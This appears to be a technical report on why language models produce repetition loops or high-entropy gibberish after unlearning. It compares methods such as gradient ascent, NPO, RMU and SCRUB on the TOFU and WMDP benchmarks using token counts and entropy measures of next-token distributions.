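# Repetition Loops and High-Entropy Gibberish After Language Model Unlearning

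## What unlearning changes in a model's predictions

Machine unlearning is the practice of removing the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model while keeping its other abilities. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) credits the idea to a 2015 paper by Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang. Much of the early work concerned classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of labels. Language models brought new reasons for unlearning because they memorize parts of their training text, which contains private details and copyrighted books. Privacy laws in the European Union and California let people demand the deletion of their data. For safety, a developer may also want a model to know less about making weapons.

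The forget set contains the examples whose influence should disappear, and the retain set contains those on which the model's behavior should stay the same. All the methods in this report train the finished model further, adjusting its weights over a few passes through the forget set to reduce a new loss (the number that training tries to lower). Users see the effects only in the model's predictions of the next word.

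### From logits to text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes one real number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. If token $i$ has logit $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The result is the next-token distribution. Its probabilities are all positive and sum to one, so they behave like a fixed budget: whatever training takes away from one token has to turn up on others. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in view:

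$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A decoding rule then picks a token from each distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Many systems remove unlikely tokens before sampling. The usual procedure, described in *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025), keeps a smaller set of tokens at each step and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Under any of these rules, the chosen token is added to the text the model uses for its next prediction, so a bad token becomes part of the input for every later one.

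### Entropy and the effective number of tokens

Distributions differ in how spread out they are, and entropy puts a number on the spread:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln N$, when $N$ tokens share the probability equally. *Grammar Specialization through Entropy Thresholds* already used the same sum in 1994 to express how hard it is to guess the next word of a string.

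In a toy example, a model with a vocabulary of four city names must complete the sentence "The author was born in". Its logits are 4.575 for Baku and 0 for each of Lima, Oslo and Kuwait. The exponentials are about 97, 1, 1 and 1, so softmax gives probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. Baku contributes $0.97 \times 0.030 \approx 0.030$ to the entropy, and each of the other cities contributes $0.01 \times 4.605 \approx 0.046$. The total is about 0.168 nats, most of it from the three unlikely cities. If all four logits were equal, each city would have a probability of 0.25, and the entropy would be $\ln 4 \approx 1.386$ nats.

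The exponential of entropy, $e^H$, is easier to picture than a value in nats. It is the effective number of tokens, meaning the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy. The peaked example has 1.18 effective tokens and the flat one has exactly 4. Yang and colleagues compare this number to a fair die with that many sides. They average entropy over a whole output before taking the exponential, and call the result the branching factor.

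| Distribution | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaked | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.168 | 1.18 |
| Flat | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.386 | 4 |

A real vocabulary leaves far more room at the top. With 32,000 tokens, the largest possible entropy is about 10.4 nats.

Entropy does not depend on which tokens hold the probability. If the 0.97 moved from Baku to Oslo, the model would be confidently wrong and the entropy would still be 0.168. Low entropy is also not a sign of damage in itself. Yang and colleagues compared base models, trained only on raw text, with versions trained further as helpful assistants. At the start of an answer, the effective number could fall from about 12 in the base model to about 1.2 in the assistant. Healthy chat models often put nearly all the probability on one token, so an unlearned model's entropy means little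 until it is compared with a healthy model's entropy on the same prompts.

### Four ways to write the loss

In what follows, $p_\theta$ is the model during unlearning, $p_0$ is the original model, $D_F$ is the forget set, and $D_R$ is the retain set. Each method below adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower its loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the examples.

**Gradient ascent (GA)** reverses ordinary training:

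$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

Gradient ascent makes the forget-set answers less and less likely. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) was among the first papers to apply it to large language models. Yao and colleagues chose it because it needs only examples of what the model should stop producing, which are cheaper to collect than examples of good answers.

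**Gradient difference (GradDiff)** adds ordinary training on the retain set:

$$L_{\text{GradDiff}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{D_R}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

It makes forget-set answers less likely and retain-set answers more likely at the same time.

**Negative preference optimization (NPO)**, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, works with a ratio of probabilities:

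$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes each forget-set answer less likely than it was under the original model. As the ratio of the answer's current probability to its original probability falls, NPO gives less weight to that answer's gradient. The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly the weight falls, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, the training steps become those of gradient ascent.

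**Representation misdirection (RMU)** works on the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, write its forget loss as

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2\right],$$

where $h_\theta(x)$ is the activation at one middle layer, $u$ is a random vector that stays fixed throughout training, and $c$ sets its length. It drives the activations on forget-set text toward that one vector. The full method has a second term that holds activations on retain-set text close to those of the original model. Researchers usually give GA and NPO some kind of retain term as well, at which point GA becomes GradDiff or a near relative of it.

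None of these forget losses includes a replacement for the answer it removes. GA and NPO lower the probability of a particular string, and softmax shifts that probability to other outputs, but neither loss specifies which ones. RMU's forget loss does not use output probabilities. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, also tried a method that does specify a replacement, by training the model to answer every forget-set question with "I do not know the answer" or one of about a hundred variants.

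A second gap concerns grammar. One answer in Maini and colleagues' data is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." Only the last two words carry the fact, and the others would suit almost any novelist. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) defines a model as having forgotten the fact if the factual tokens have become unlikely, and as still fluent if the function tokens, which carry grammar and structure, are about as likely as before. By these definitions, a model can forget without losing fluency. But the GA loss sums the log-probabilities of all the answer's tokens, so training on it lowers the probability of "writes in the genre of" along with "Historical Fiction".

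### Two test settings

Most of the evidence in later sections comes from two benchmarks. The first, TOFU (the Task of Fictitious Unlearning), tests the removal of invented knowledge. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors, then fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs. Fine-tuning raised Llama-2-7B's ROUGE score, which here measures how much of the reference answer reappears, in order, in the model's answer, from 0.36 to 0.98. The unlearning task is to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10%). Because the authors are fictitious, the experimenters know exactly which training data taught the model about them. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

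TOFU has two main scores, model utility and forget quality. Model utility combines nine measurements on questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and world facts. Forget quality uses the forget set and is based on the ratio between the probability the model gives to some wrong answers and the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right one. A statistical test then checks whether these ratios look like those of a model that never saw the forget set. Maini and colleagues note that a model that writes gibberish may give right and wrong answers similar, very low probabilities, and so pass the test. They rely on model utility to catch such models, but model utility leaves out the forget set, so a model that writes incoherent text only on forget-set questions could do well on both scores.

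The second benchmark, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), tests knowledge that somebody might actually want removed. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, commissioned multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry that stand in for knowledge useful in building weapons. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, used 3,668 of these questions. Li and colleagues kept the questions out of training. Their forget set consisted of biology papers from PubMed and cybersecurity documents from GitHub, and their retain set was Wikipedia text. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses much the same recipe. Unlearning succeeds if accuracy on the hazardous questions drops toward 25%, the rate of blind guessing among four options, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, holds steady.

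Li and colleagues score a WMDP question by comparing the model's logits for the letters A, B, C and D and taking the highest as its answer. The model doesn't write any sentences, so its accuracy can be at chance whether it would have written a coherent wrong answer or gibberish. They test fluency separately, but on general conversation rather than the hazardous topics.

### The standard of comparison

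The usual standard for unlearning is that a model should respond as if it had never learned the forgotten material. The ideal is therefore a model trained from the start without the forget set. Chen and colleagues call this retraining the gold standard but computationally infeasible for large language models, which is why approximate methods exist. Retraining is practical for TOFU because its knowledge enters during a short fine-tuning run. Maini and colleagues fine-tune another copy on the retain set alone and call it the retain model. The same approach is not feasible for WMDP, since its knowledge comes from the original training on an enormous body of text.

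The retain model answers fluently. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) gives an example that asks what inspiration Elvin Mammadov, one of the invented authors, took from his home city of Baku. The retain model, which had not been trained on Mammadov, replied in good English that the city's rich history, diverse culture and lively atmosphere often appear in his works. Scores across many questions are consistent with this. In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024), the retain model's ROUGE on forget-set questions was 0.42, against 0.95 for the model trained on the answers, while its utility was almost the same (0.545 against 0.552). Much of that 0.42 presumably comes from stock phrasing and words already in the question, since Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 before training on any of the invented authors.

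The retain model is an imperfect standard because it can guess correctly, as the Mammadov example also shows. Its guess was nearly right, since the reference answer mentions Baku's rich culture, history and bustling life. In the same paper, GPT-4o, acting as judge, found target knowledge in 23.75% of the retain model's replies to direct questions. Some of what looks like memory in an unlearned model may therefore be good guessing. Still, the retain model shows that ignorance of an author does not make a language model incoherent. Zhang and colleagues say unlearning should aim for answers with similar templates but incorrect entities.

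Yao and colleagues state that they do not aim to match a retrained model. If the purpose is to stop harmful replies and the developer has no examples of good ones, they accept nonsensical strings as output, because one harmful answer can damage trust more than many useless ones. That is a reasonable position for a developer with few resources and a single urgent problem, but it leaves open whether the model has lost the knowledge and whether the damage reaches other topics.

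Garbled text, meaning unreadable output of any kind, is common enough after unlearning that researchers have started to score it. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) runs a gibberish classifier over a model's answers to forget-set questions and reports the average score as fluency. A model can write nonsense because it puts nearly all its probability on one wrong token or because it spreads the probability almost evenly over thousands of tokens, and a single average can't distinguish the two. When an unlearned model's output is unreadable, which of these failures occurred, and what caused it?

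## Sorting broken outputs by what the text looks like

A diagnosis can begin with reading the model's answers, which is enough to separate garbled text into several kinds without access to the model's probabilities. Two papers print enough samples to show the range. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU and abstracts of scientific papers. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, removed real facts from three models, including facts about the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger.

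### Four kinds of garbled text

The simplest kind is one token repeated. Lu and colleagues illustrate the outputs that gradient ascent favors with an example from a collapsed model. When asked which book by Edward Patrick Sullivan, an invented author, best shows the influence of his father's work as a radiologist, the model output the word "keen" eight times.

A loop can also repeat a whole sentence. In the same paper, a model unlearned with NPO began with a readable remark about civil engineering as a profession, then wrote "Moreover. It instilled a sense of discipline." three times. A single round has little wrong with it apart from the stranded "Moreover".

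Other outputs consist of word fragments and punctuation. A model unlearned with SCRUB (described below) produced a string that starts ", Sin to,.-inA D R R. T A: D.A- B." and continues in the same way.

The last kind consists of ordinary words in a senseless order. When Peleg and colleagues asked a model unlearned with RMU which American carmaker produces the Challenger, its answer began "201 on in what answer was next in the year Answer is".

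The first two kinds are repetition loops. Fragments and senseless word strings look like high-entropy gibberish, but they only qualify if the model's next-token distribution was also flat, which readers can't confirm from the text alone.

### Two counts that separate them

Two measures make the sorting less subjective. The longest run is the most times any one token appears in a row. The share of distinct tokens is the number of different tokens divided by the total number. In the figures below, each word, stray group of letters or punctuation mark counts as one token, except that quotation marks and hyphens inside words are not counted. Tokens that differ only in capitalization count as different.

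Each copy of the repeated sentence has seven words and two full stops, so three copies make 27 tokens. Eight of these are distinct, a share of $8/27 \approx 0.30$. No token follows itself, so the longest run is 1. The quoted fragments contain 20 tokens, 12 of them distinct, and the double "R" makes the longest run 2. In the 12-token word string, only "in" appears twice.

| Text | Tokens | Longest run | Share of distinct tokens |
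|---|---|---|---|
| One token repeated ("keen") | 8 | 8 | 0.13 |
| Sentence repeated | 27 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Fragments | 20 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Words in senseless order | 12 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Readable answer from a retrained model | 20 | 1 | 0.90 |

A long run identifies a one-token loop. A low share of distinct tokens with a short run points to a loop of several tokens. The counts help much less with the other kinds. The last row is a retrained model's answer to the Sullivan question, which names a made-up book called "The X-Ray of Shadows". Its scores are almost the same as those of the senseless word string, so a person or a language model still has to read the text to tell the two apart.

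The second count depends on length. Ten rounds of the repeated sentence would contain 90 tokens but only eight different ones, a share of 0.09. Healthy text also reuses more words as it gets longer, so the share is only comparable between outputs of similar length. It also helps to count in short windows, because an output can change partway through. After its first 12 tokens, the carmaker answer continued for another 20 with little more than "in the year" and "in the answer". The share is 0.92 for the first 12 tokens and 0.34 for all 32. The answer starts as a senseless string and ends close to a loop, so a single label would be misleading.

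Both counts miss some loops. Asked for the launch pad of Challenger's final mission, one of Peleg and colleagues' models wrote "Pad 14 14 15 16 17 18 19 20" and carried on. Eight of those nine tokens are different and the longest run is 2, yet the model is plainly stuck in a pattern. Another model wrote "NoNoNo", which a program that splits text at spaces would count as one word. Counting the model's own tokens fixes the problem with missing spaces, but it still misses the rising numbers.

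### How often each method produced garbled text

Lu and colleagues also measured how common garbled text was. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B-chat on TOFU and then tried to remove 400 question-and-answer pairs (10% of the data). They trained LoRA adapters, which are small added sets of weights, instead of the full model. They searched four learning rates for the comparison methods and ran the main experiments with three random seeds. They reported the percentage of answers to forget-set questions that were gibberish, their word for garbled text of every kind.

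DareU, the method in the table that the paper introduces, uses reinforcement learning. A classifier estimates whose data influenced an answer, and the model receives a higher reward when the classifier does not trace the answer to the forget set. SCuReNewton, also in the table, uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope to choose each update.

| Method | Gibberish rate | ROUGE on forget set | ROUGE on retain set | Description of typical gibberish |
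|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 100% | 0.000 | 0.001 | Severely repeated tokens |
| SCRUB | 45.25% | 0.268 | 0.302 | High fragmentation |
| NPO | 23.58% | 0.286 | 0.318 | Repeated sentences |
| SCuReNewton | 10.75% | 0.292 | 0.270 | None given |
| DareU | 4.08% | 0.407 | 0.797 | Repeated phrases |
| GradDiff | 0% | 0.419 | 0.601 | None |
| Retrained model | 0% | 0.381 | 0.917 | None |

GA destroyed the model's answers on both the forget and retain sets, with ROUGE close to zero on each. GradDiff, which adds a retain term, produced no gibberish. Its retain-set ROUGE was still well below the retrained model's, so readable answers did not mean that the model had kept all its knowledge of the other authors.

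SCRUB, NPO and SCuReNewton all had ROUGE scores between 0.26 and 0.30 on the forget set, but their gibberish rates ranged from about 11% to 45%. ROUGE would not have revealed this difference in readability, because a fluent wrong answer and a page of punctuation can both have low overlap with the reference answer.

The rates need some caution because Lu and colleagues do not explain how they decided that an answer was gibberish. They also report a spread of ±0.00 for every rate, which cannot be right for NPO. If each run covered the 400 questions, NPO's rate of 23.58% would be an average of 94.3 answers, so the runs must have differed. The typical samples are single examples chosen to illustrate each method, and Lu and colleagues do not report what fraction of each method's gibberish they represent.

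DareU's sample is a list of six geology books, four of which have "Karachi Karst" in the title. The list is repetitive and silly, but easy to read. A stricter definition of gibberish might have excluded it and lowered DareU's gibberish rate.

### SCRUB and the limits of reading the loss

SCRUB is an awkward case for anyone hoping to predict the text from the general aim of the method. Like GA, it pushes the model away from its old behavior on the forget set, yet its typical output was fragments. Kurmanji and colleagues proposed the method in 2023. As Lu and colleagues describe it, training has three aims, which can be written, leaving out the weights on each term, as

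$$L_{\text{SCRUB}} = -\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[D(p_0, p_\theta)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{D_R}\left[D(p_0, p_\theta)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{D_R}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ more. The first term pushes the model's predictions away from the original model's on the forget set. The second keeps them close to the original's on the retain set, and the third is ordinary training on the retain set.

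GA lowers the probability of one recorded answer, while SCRUB's first term moves the whole next-token distribution away from the original model's. A near-certain wrong prediction and a nearly flat distribution would both increase this divergence. The fragments suggest a flat distribution, but confirming that requires measuring the entropy of the predictions.

SCRUB's results also varied widely with the random seed. Across the three seeds, its forget-set ROUGE averaged 0.268 with a standard deviation of 0.226. Depending on the seed, the model seems to have been either badly damaged or still able to remember a good deal. One sample of fragments is therefore weak evidence of what SCRUB does in general.

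### Ten harmless questions about the word "Challenger"

In July 2026, Peleg and colleagues reported a small test of whether garbled text spreads to harmless questions. They used several methods to unlearn the Challenger disaster from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The forget set contained 25 questions that named Challenger, plus rephrasings of them. The retain set covered related topics, such as other space missions, but did not contain the word "Challenger".

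The researchers then asked ten questions that used "Challenger" in some other sense. One was about the ocean trench Challenger Deep, one about the muscle car, and another about the letters in the word. A successful model would answer them as the original model did, even where the original was wrong. The researchers also asked each question with a lowercase "challenger".

The RMU model garbled all ten answers when "Challenger" was capitalized. When the word was lowercase, it gave plausible answers, though many were wrong. For example, asked for the opposite of "challenger" in a title competition, it answered "Adversary". Peleg and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a filter tied to the capitalized token rather than to the disaster. The test had only ten questions, but their main results agree with it. The RMU model revealed only 4% of the facts when asked direct questions, which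 name Challenger. Adding indirect questions that leave out the name raised the figure to 80%.

RMU's garbled answers took different forms. On the question about letters, the model repeated "Answer". On others, it strung together "in", "what" and "is" without sense, and on the Challenger Deep question it produced a senseless string, then repeated "go". In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) class RMU as a method that acts on a model's hidden states, and GradDiff and NPO as methods that act on its outputs. Both kinds of method produced repetition, so a loop alone does not identify which kind caused it. The decoding rule can also affect whether a loop appears.

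GradDiff did badly with either spelling. Peleg and colleagues describe its answers as consistently degraded, often repetitive or incoherent. One answer about Challenger Deep began "The G V I C C is the first to be named". "Consistently" is a little too strong, because in one of their printed examples GradDiff correctly answers "Dodge" to the question about the car.

JensUn failed in a different way. It trains the model to answer forget-set questions with a chosen reply, "No idea", but the model often wrote "NoNoNo" instead. On the harmless questions, "No" appeared in six of the ten answers with a capital letter and two of the ten with a lowercase one. Some of those answers were fluent, including one that said, falsely, that no letter appears twice in "Challenger". The six out of ten therefore measures how far the refusal had spread, and only some of those answers were garbled. JensUn also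 shows that a loop can develop from a reply the model was trained to give. GA's loss contains no target reply, although its loops may look much the same.

The model unlearned with PDU, which treats unlearning as a constrained optimization problem, answered all the harmless questions fluently. But across direct, indirect and reversed questions, it still revealed 92% of the facts about the disaster at least once, so its fluency on the harmless ones is hard to attribute to precise unlearning.

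### One rate for different failures

Peleg and colleagues also measured gibberish on the forget-set questions, using another language model as the judge. To check the judge, they asked 14 people to label answers as gibberish or not. They defined gibberish for the raters as "nonsensical, random words, incoherent" and told them to ignore whether an answer was correct. The judge and the raters disagreed on only 4 of 278 answers, so the measure seems a reliable guide to whether people can read the text.

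The people did not separate loops from random words, and the resulting rate combines both. JensUn scored very high gibberish rates, and the printed examples of its failures are mostly repetitions of "No", so the judge evidently counted many loops as gibberish. When discussing the "Challenger" test, the researchers also called all ten of RMU's answers gibberish, and these included both repeated tokens and senseless strings.

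The table below comes from an experiment in which Peleg and colleagues removed four topics from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one after another. The examples are answers to questions on those topics.

| Method | Gibberish rate | Examples of answers |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 84.1% | "Reverend Reverend Rees Rees is not correct" |
| PDU | 79.6% | "Paul B B B B"; "Roche genentech ceo roche genentech ceo" |
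| JensUn | 77.2% | "No no no no" |
| NPO | 25.3% | "Space shuttle space station I think I have the answer" |
| Original model | 0.4% | "Pad 39B" |

The first three rates are within seven percentage points of one another, but the examples differ in ways the rates don't show. JensUn repeated the start of its intended refusal. PDU repeated a letter in one answer and a phrase in another. GradDiff mixed repeated names with a remark about a wrong answer, and elsewhere gave a readable but irrelevant reply about space, time and quantum mechanics.

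The rates also depend heavily on the training setup, not only on the method. GradDiff produced no gibberish in Lu and colleagues' experiment, which trained for one pass through the data. Peleg and colleagues trained for 20 passes on each topic, with different models and data. When they removed the four topics together instead of in sequence, GradDiff's rate on the same Llama model fell from 84.1% to 32.0%.

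Peleg and colleagues measured repetition separately, but on ordinary requests instead of forget-set questions. They calculated how varied the two- and three-word sequences were in answers to 500 general prompts, with lower scores meaning more repetition. The original Llama model scored 752. After the four topics were removed in sequence, NPO scored 600, the lowest of the methods in the table, even though it had the lowest gibberish rate of the four methods on forget-set questions. On Ministral, another small model, NPO again had the lowest gibberish rate of the four, but JensUn was the most repetitive. Repetition on everyday requests is therefore a poor substitute for counting loops in the garbled answers. Researchers could calculate the longest run and the share of distinct tokens in those answers with very little computation, and publish both beside the gibberish rate.

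## Measuring the next-token distribution

One answer from a model unlearned with PDU, the constrained-optimization method, shows why it is worth measuring the probabilities directly. The model answered a forget-set question with "Paul B B B B". *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) defines PDU's forget loss so that it reaches zero only when all the logits are equal, which means training aims at a perfectly flat distribution. Sampling from a flat distribution would give unrelated tokens, yet this answer was a loop. Training may have stopped far from its target, or the decoding rule may have turned a fairly flat distribution into repetitive text.

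A signature is a text pattern together with the shape of the next-token distribution behind it. A loop can come from low-entropy collapse, in which one token has nearly all the probability. A loop from a flat distribution looks the same in the text but has a different signature.

### Entropy, maximum probability and top-k mass

Besides entropy, two simpler numbers help to describe a next-token distribution: the maximum probability, which belongs to the likeliest token, and the top-$k$ mass, which is the total probability of the $k$ likeliest tokens:

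$$P_{\max} = \max_i p_i, \qquad M_k = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} p_i.$$

In the four-city example, the peaked distribution has a maximum probability of 0.97 and a top-2 mass of 0.98. The flat one has 0.25 and 0.50.

Tracking only the probability of the right answer leaves the shape almost completely open. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, work out the limits. If one token has probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $N$ tokens, entropy is lowest when a single rival takes everything else, and highest when the other $N-1$ tokens share it equally:

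$$H_{\min} = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

$$H_{\max} = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{N-1}.$$

If unlearning has cut the right token's probability to 0.001 in a model with a 32,000-token vocabulary, the entropy could be anything from 0.008 to 10.37 nats, nearly the whole possible range. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about losses that only lower a token's probability. The lost probability may move to one other token, such as a close synonym, and leave the distribution as peaked as before.

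Maximum probability is more informative, but a mid-range value is still ambiguous. When the top token has probability 0.5, the same formulas allow an entropy between 0.69 and 5.88 nats, or between 2 and about 358 effective tokens. Top-$k$ mass helps here because it distinguishes a few likely alternatives from a long tail of unlikely ones.

Estimating entropy from the top tokens alone is riskier. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, do this during training to save computation. If $S$ is the top-$k$ mass and $\hat{p}$ is the top-$k$ distribution rescaled to sum to one, the full entropy is

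$$H(p) = S\,H(\hat{p}) - S \ln S + H_{\text{tail}}.$$

The shortcut uses only $H(\hat{p})$, which is accurate when $S$ is close to one, as it is for a collapsed model. But if $S$ is 0.687, as in one of the RMU measurements below, the remaining 0.313 of the probability could add as much as 4 nats when spread over a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Entropy over the whole vocabulary is therefore a better measure for detecting gibberish.

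Vocabulary size also affects entropy comparisons between models. The maximum entropy for a vocabulary of $N$ tokens is $\ln N$, which is about 10.4 nats for 32,000 tokens and 11.8 for 128,000. *BLADE* (2026) divides entropy by this maximum so that one target works for both sizes. An entropy of 7 nats is then 67% of the maximum for the smaller vocabulary and 60% for the larger.

### Which position to measure

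Every token in an answer has its own distribution, so a researcher has to choose where to look.

The simplest place to measure the distribution is at the first token of the answer. This requires no reference answer, and the original and unlearned models get the same prompt, so any difference between their distributions comes from the weights. But the first token rarely contains the fact being tested. In the TOFU answer about Carmen Montenegro, a model could assign high probability to her name, which is already in the question, and still be unable to predict the genre.

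The first token also comes too early to show how an answer develops. Chen and colleagues asked an RMU-unlearned Zephyr-7B about a gene therapy for viral diseases. Its answer included "To Ponder were observed to be causing to were already" and ended in a long run of the letter "g", which a measurement at the first token would not show.

A researcher can instead feed the model the reference answer, one token at a time, and record its prediction at each step. This lets the researcher examine the fact itself, but an average over the whole answer combines informative tokens, which carry the answer's content, with structural ones such as "the". Koh and colleagues found that informative tokens tend to have higher entropy than structural ones. On Xu and colleagues' main benchmark, tokens that carried the target knowledge made up less than 10% of responses, so a large change at those tokens could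 barely affect the average.

Unlearning can also damage the wrong tokens. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, used GA on a model that answers questions about pictures. One answer to be forgotten gave a person's birthplace as Copenhagen. After unlearning, the model got some ordinary words wrong, with predictions such as "This am", while "C" and "open", the first two pieces of "Copenhagen", tended to survive. The next-token distribution would therefore look almost unchanged at the name but broken at the second word of the sentence.

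The best place to test for the fact is usually the first token of the name or phrase that expresses it. After the tokens "C" and "open", "hagen" is almost certain whether or not the model retains the fact about this person. Xu and colleagues found that the changes from unlearning were concentrated on the first token of each such phrase. Zhai and colleagues apply their forget loss only to the first few tokens for the same reason.

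However, using the reference answer conditions the model on clean, correct text that it might never write itself. A model that gets stuck in a loop when generating its own text may still make reasonable predictions partway through the reference answer, so this measurement can miss the failure.

Measuring along the model's own continuation avoids this problem, since it uses the text people would see. But after the first few tokens, the original and unlearned models are continuing different text, so a difference in entropy reflects both the change in the weights and the change in the text. The decoding rule also affects it. Averages can again hide changes within an answer. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens with an entropy of 5 nats each, then falls into a loop for 80 tokens at 0.05 nats each. The average is 1.04 nats, or fewer than 3 effective tokens, although the answer started out almost as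 gibberish. Plotting entropy by position would show the drop.

### What RMU and NPO did to four models

Chen and colleagues measured the next-token distribution immediately after the prompt in four chat models, before and after unlearning hazardous knowledge with RMU or NPO. They used WMDP prompts, which cover the unlearned topics, and MMLU prompts on other topics. Each cell below gives the values for the original, RMU and NPO models, in that order.

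| Prompts | Model | Entropy | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Top-k mass | Maximum probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Zephyr-7B | 1.963 → 3.875 → 0.001 | 0.609 → 0.590 → 0.122 | 0.993 → 0.858 → 1.000 | 0.621 → 0.542 → 1.000 |
| WMDP | Yi-34B | 1.841 → 4.212 → 0.468 | 0.552 → 0.864 → 0.677 | 0.998 → 0.901 → 0.963 | 0.575 → 0.343 → 0.943 |
| WMDP | Llama-3.1-8B | 4.434 → 7.288 → 0.000 | 0.352 → 0.450 → 0.129 | 0.923 → 0.687 → 1.000 | 0.279 → 0.151 → 1.000 |
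| WMDP | Qwen2.5-14B | 3.645 → 5.572 → 3.645 | 0.534 → 0.420 → 0.534 | 0.957 → 0.842 → 0.957 | 0.369 → 0.239 → 0.369 |
| MMLU | Zephyr-7B | 3.374 → 3.484 → 0.463 | 0.334 → 0.325 → 0.182 | 0.965 → 0.962 → 1.000 | 0.406 → 0.391 → 0.872 |
| MMLU | Yi-34B | 1.889 → 2.072 → 5.972 | 0.504 → 0.499 → 0.371 | 0.998 → 0.995 → 0.446 | 0.586 → 0.575 → 0.291 |
| MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B | 5.556 → 5.806 → 1.257 | 0.239 → 0.242 → 0.214 | 0.850 → 0.836 → 0.972 | 0.196 → 0.194 → 0.826 |
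| MMLU | Qwen2.5-14B | 4.107 → 4.565 → 4.107 | 0.404 → 0.372 → 0.404 | 0.940 → 0.916 → 0.940 | 0.350 → 0.309 → 0.350 |

On the forgotten topics, RMU raised entropy in all four models. NPO cut it to about a quarter of its original value in Yi and to nearly zero in Zephyr and Llama, which then assigned nearly all the probability to one token.

Qwen's NPO values look wrong for both kinds of prompt, because they match the original model's to three decimal places in every column. NPO cut this model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 80.5% to 39.4%, so its predictions must have changed. Most likely, somebody measured the original model twice or copied its values twice. That leaves three models with usable NPO values.

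The Jensen–Shannon column is also a problem. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and Chen and colleagues define the column as the distance from the original model. The original model's distance from itself should be zero, but the table gives values between 0.239 and 0.609 for it. Without an explanation of what the column measures, it is safer to ignore it.

### Flat, but not uniform

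Entropies are easier to picture when converted to effective numbers of tokens, but the conversion depends on the base of the logarithm. Chen and colleagues' definitions specify neither the base nor the value of $k$. The entropy values give reason to doubt the obvious guess that the logarithms are natural.

For Llama after RMU, the most likely token on WMDP prompts has an average probability of 0.151, and the top $k$ tokens together average 0.687. With these figures, entropy is highest when the other $k-1$ top tokens share 0.536 equally and the rest of the vocabulary shares 0.313 equally. If $k$ were 100, this maximum would be 7.13 nats, which is less than the reported 7.288. So either $k$ was well above 100, which would be unusual, or the entropies are in bits rather than nats. The table below gives both conversions for the WMDP prompts, with the original, RMU and NPO values in that order.

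| Model | Vocabulary (approx.) | Effective tokens if in nats | Effective tokens if in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 32,000 | 7 → 48 → 1.0 | 4 → 15 → 1.0 |
| Yi-34B | 64,000 | 6 → 67 → 1.6 | 4 → 19 → 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,000 | 84 → 1,460 → 1.0 | 22 → 156 → 1.0 |

The choice of base does not affect the direction of any change, and RMU's output is not close to uniform with either base. Even 1,460 tokens is only about 1% of Llama's vocabulary, so the RMU models still assign very low probability to most tokens.

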